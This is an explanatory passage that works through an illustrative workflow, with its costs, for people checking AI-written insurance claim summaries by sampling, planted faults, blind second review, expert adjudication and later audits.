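Suppose an insurer uses AI to write 10,000 claim summaries a month, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. Checking a summary against the file takes a reviewer six minutes and costs $4. An expert check takes longer and costs $30. Each reviewer catches 80% of faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, as before, and reviewers judge independently. These figures are illustrative.

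**Sampling.** Software sorts the summaries by risk, using the size of the claim, how unusual it is and the verdict of a different AI system. Suppose the 2,000 riskiest summaries contain 60 of the 100 faults. Reviewers check all 2,000, plus 800 chosen at random from the other 8,000. Those 800 would contain about 4 faults. The random sample shows whether the sorting works. If faults are as common there as among the risky summaries, the insurer needs a better way to sort.

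A simulation of checks on American food-assistance payments also supports reviewing some cases that AI doesn't flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), when people reviewed only flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions met an accuracy target if the AI caught all detectable errors, and 17 met it if the AI caught 60% of them. When people also reviewed some unflagged cases, the numbers were 27 and 25.

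**Private review.** The organiser adds 100 summaries with planted faults, which raises the share of faulty summaries from 2.3% to 5.7%. One reviewer checks each of the 2,900 summaries without seeing the other AI's verdict. The reviewers flag about 51 of the 64 real faults, along with 137 sound summaries. They should also catch about 80 of the planted faults, and the software tells them at once which faults were planted. With 100 planted faults, the organiser can measure the whole team's detection rate to within about 8 percentage points, but measuring each reviewer's rate takes many months of records.

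**Escalation.** A second reviewer checks the 188 flagged summaries, mixed with 188 high-risk ones that the first reviewer passed, so that the second reviewer can't tell which were flagged. Summaries that both reviewers flag go back for correction. About 48 do, of which 41 are faulty.

**Expert adjudication.** An expert decides the roughly 150 summaries on which the reviewers disagree. Only about 11 of these are faulty. If the expert recognises nine in ten of the faulty ones, the workflow finds about 51 faults in all. For summaries that depend on judgement, several experts could instead use the procedure described earlier, giving private verdicts before and after a discussion.

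Reviewers spend an extra minute on each summary recording the fault they found or, if they found none, what they checked. The expert forms a first opinion before reading these notes. The notes also show which reviewers approve everything without comment, which the software company's count of merged pull requests did not show.

**Later audit.** Each month, experts who took no part in the original checks examine a random 100 of the summaries the insurer has released, including some that nobody reviewed. Even if they find no faults in one month's sample, up to about 3% of the released summaries could still be faulty. If they find none in a year, after examining 1,200 summaries, that limit falls to about 0.25%. The insurer should also trace complaints and corrected payments back to the original verdicts, much as screening programmes count the cancers that appear after a clear result.

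| Step | Number | Cost each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated sorting | 10,000 | $0.05 | $500 |
| First private review | 2,900 | $4 | $11,600 |
| Second private review | 376 | $4 | $1,504 |
| Expert adjudication | 150 | $30 | $4,500 |
| Recording reasons | 3,276 | $0.67 | $2,184 |
| Later audit | 100 | $30 | $3,000 |
| Total | | | $23,288 |

This costs about $460 per fault found. If one reviewer checked all 10,000 summaries and an expert checked every flag, they would find about 72 faults, but at a cost of $57,250, or about $800 per fault.

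About 49 faults still get through, 36 of them in summaries that nobody reviewed. Extending the workflow to another 1,000 low-risk summaries would find about 4 of those faults, at roughly $1,700 each. The extension is worthwhile if a missed fault costs the insurer more than that on average.

The result depends heavily on the reviewers' attention. If their detection rate fell to 60%, the workflow would find about 38 faults instead of 51. The insurer would see fewer flags and could mistake this for an improvement in the AI's work. The planted faults would show the real cause, because reviewers would catch about 60 of them instead of 80.
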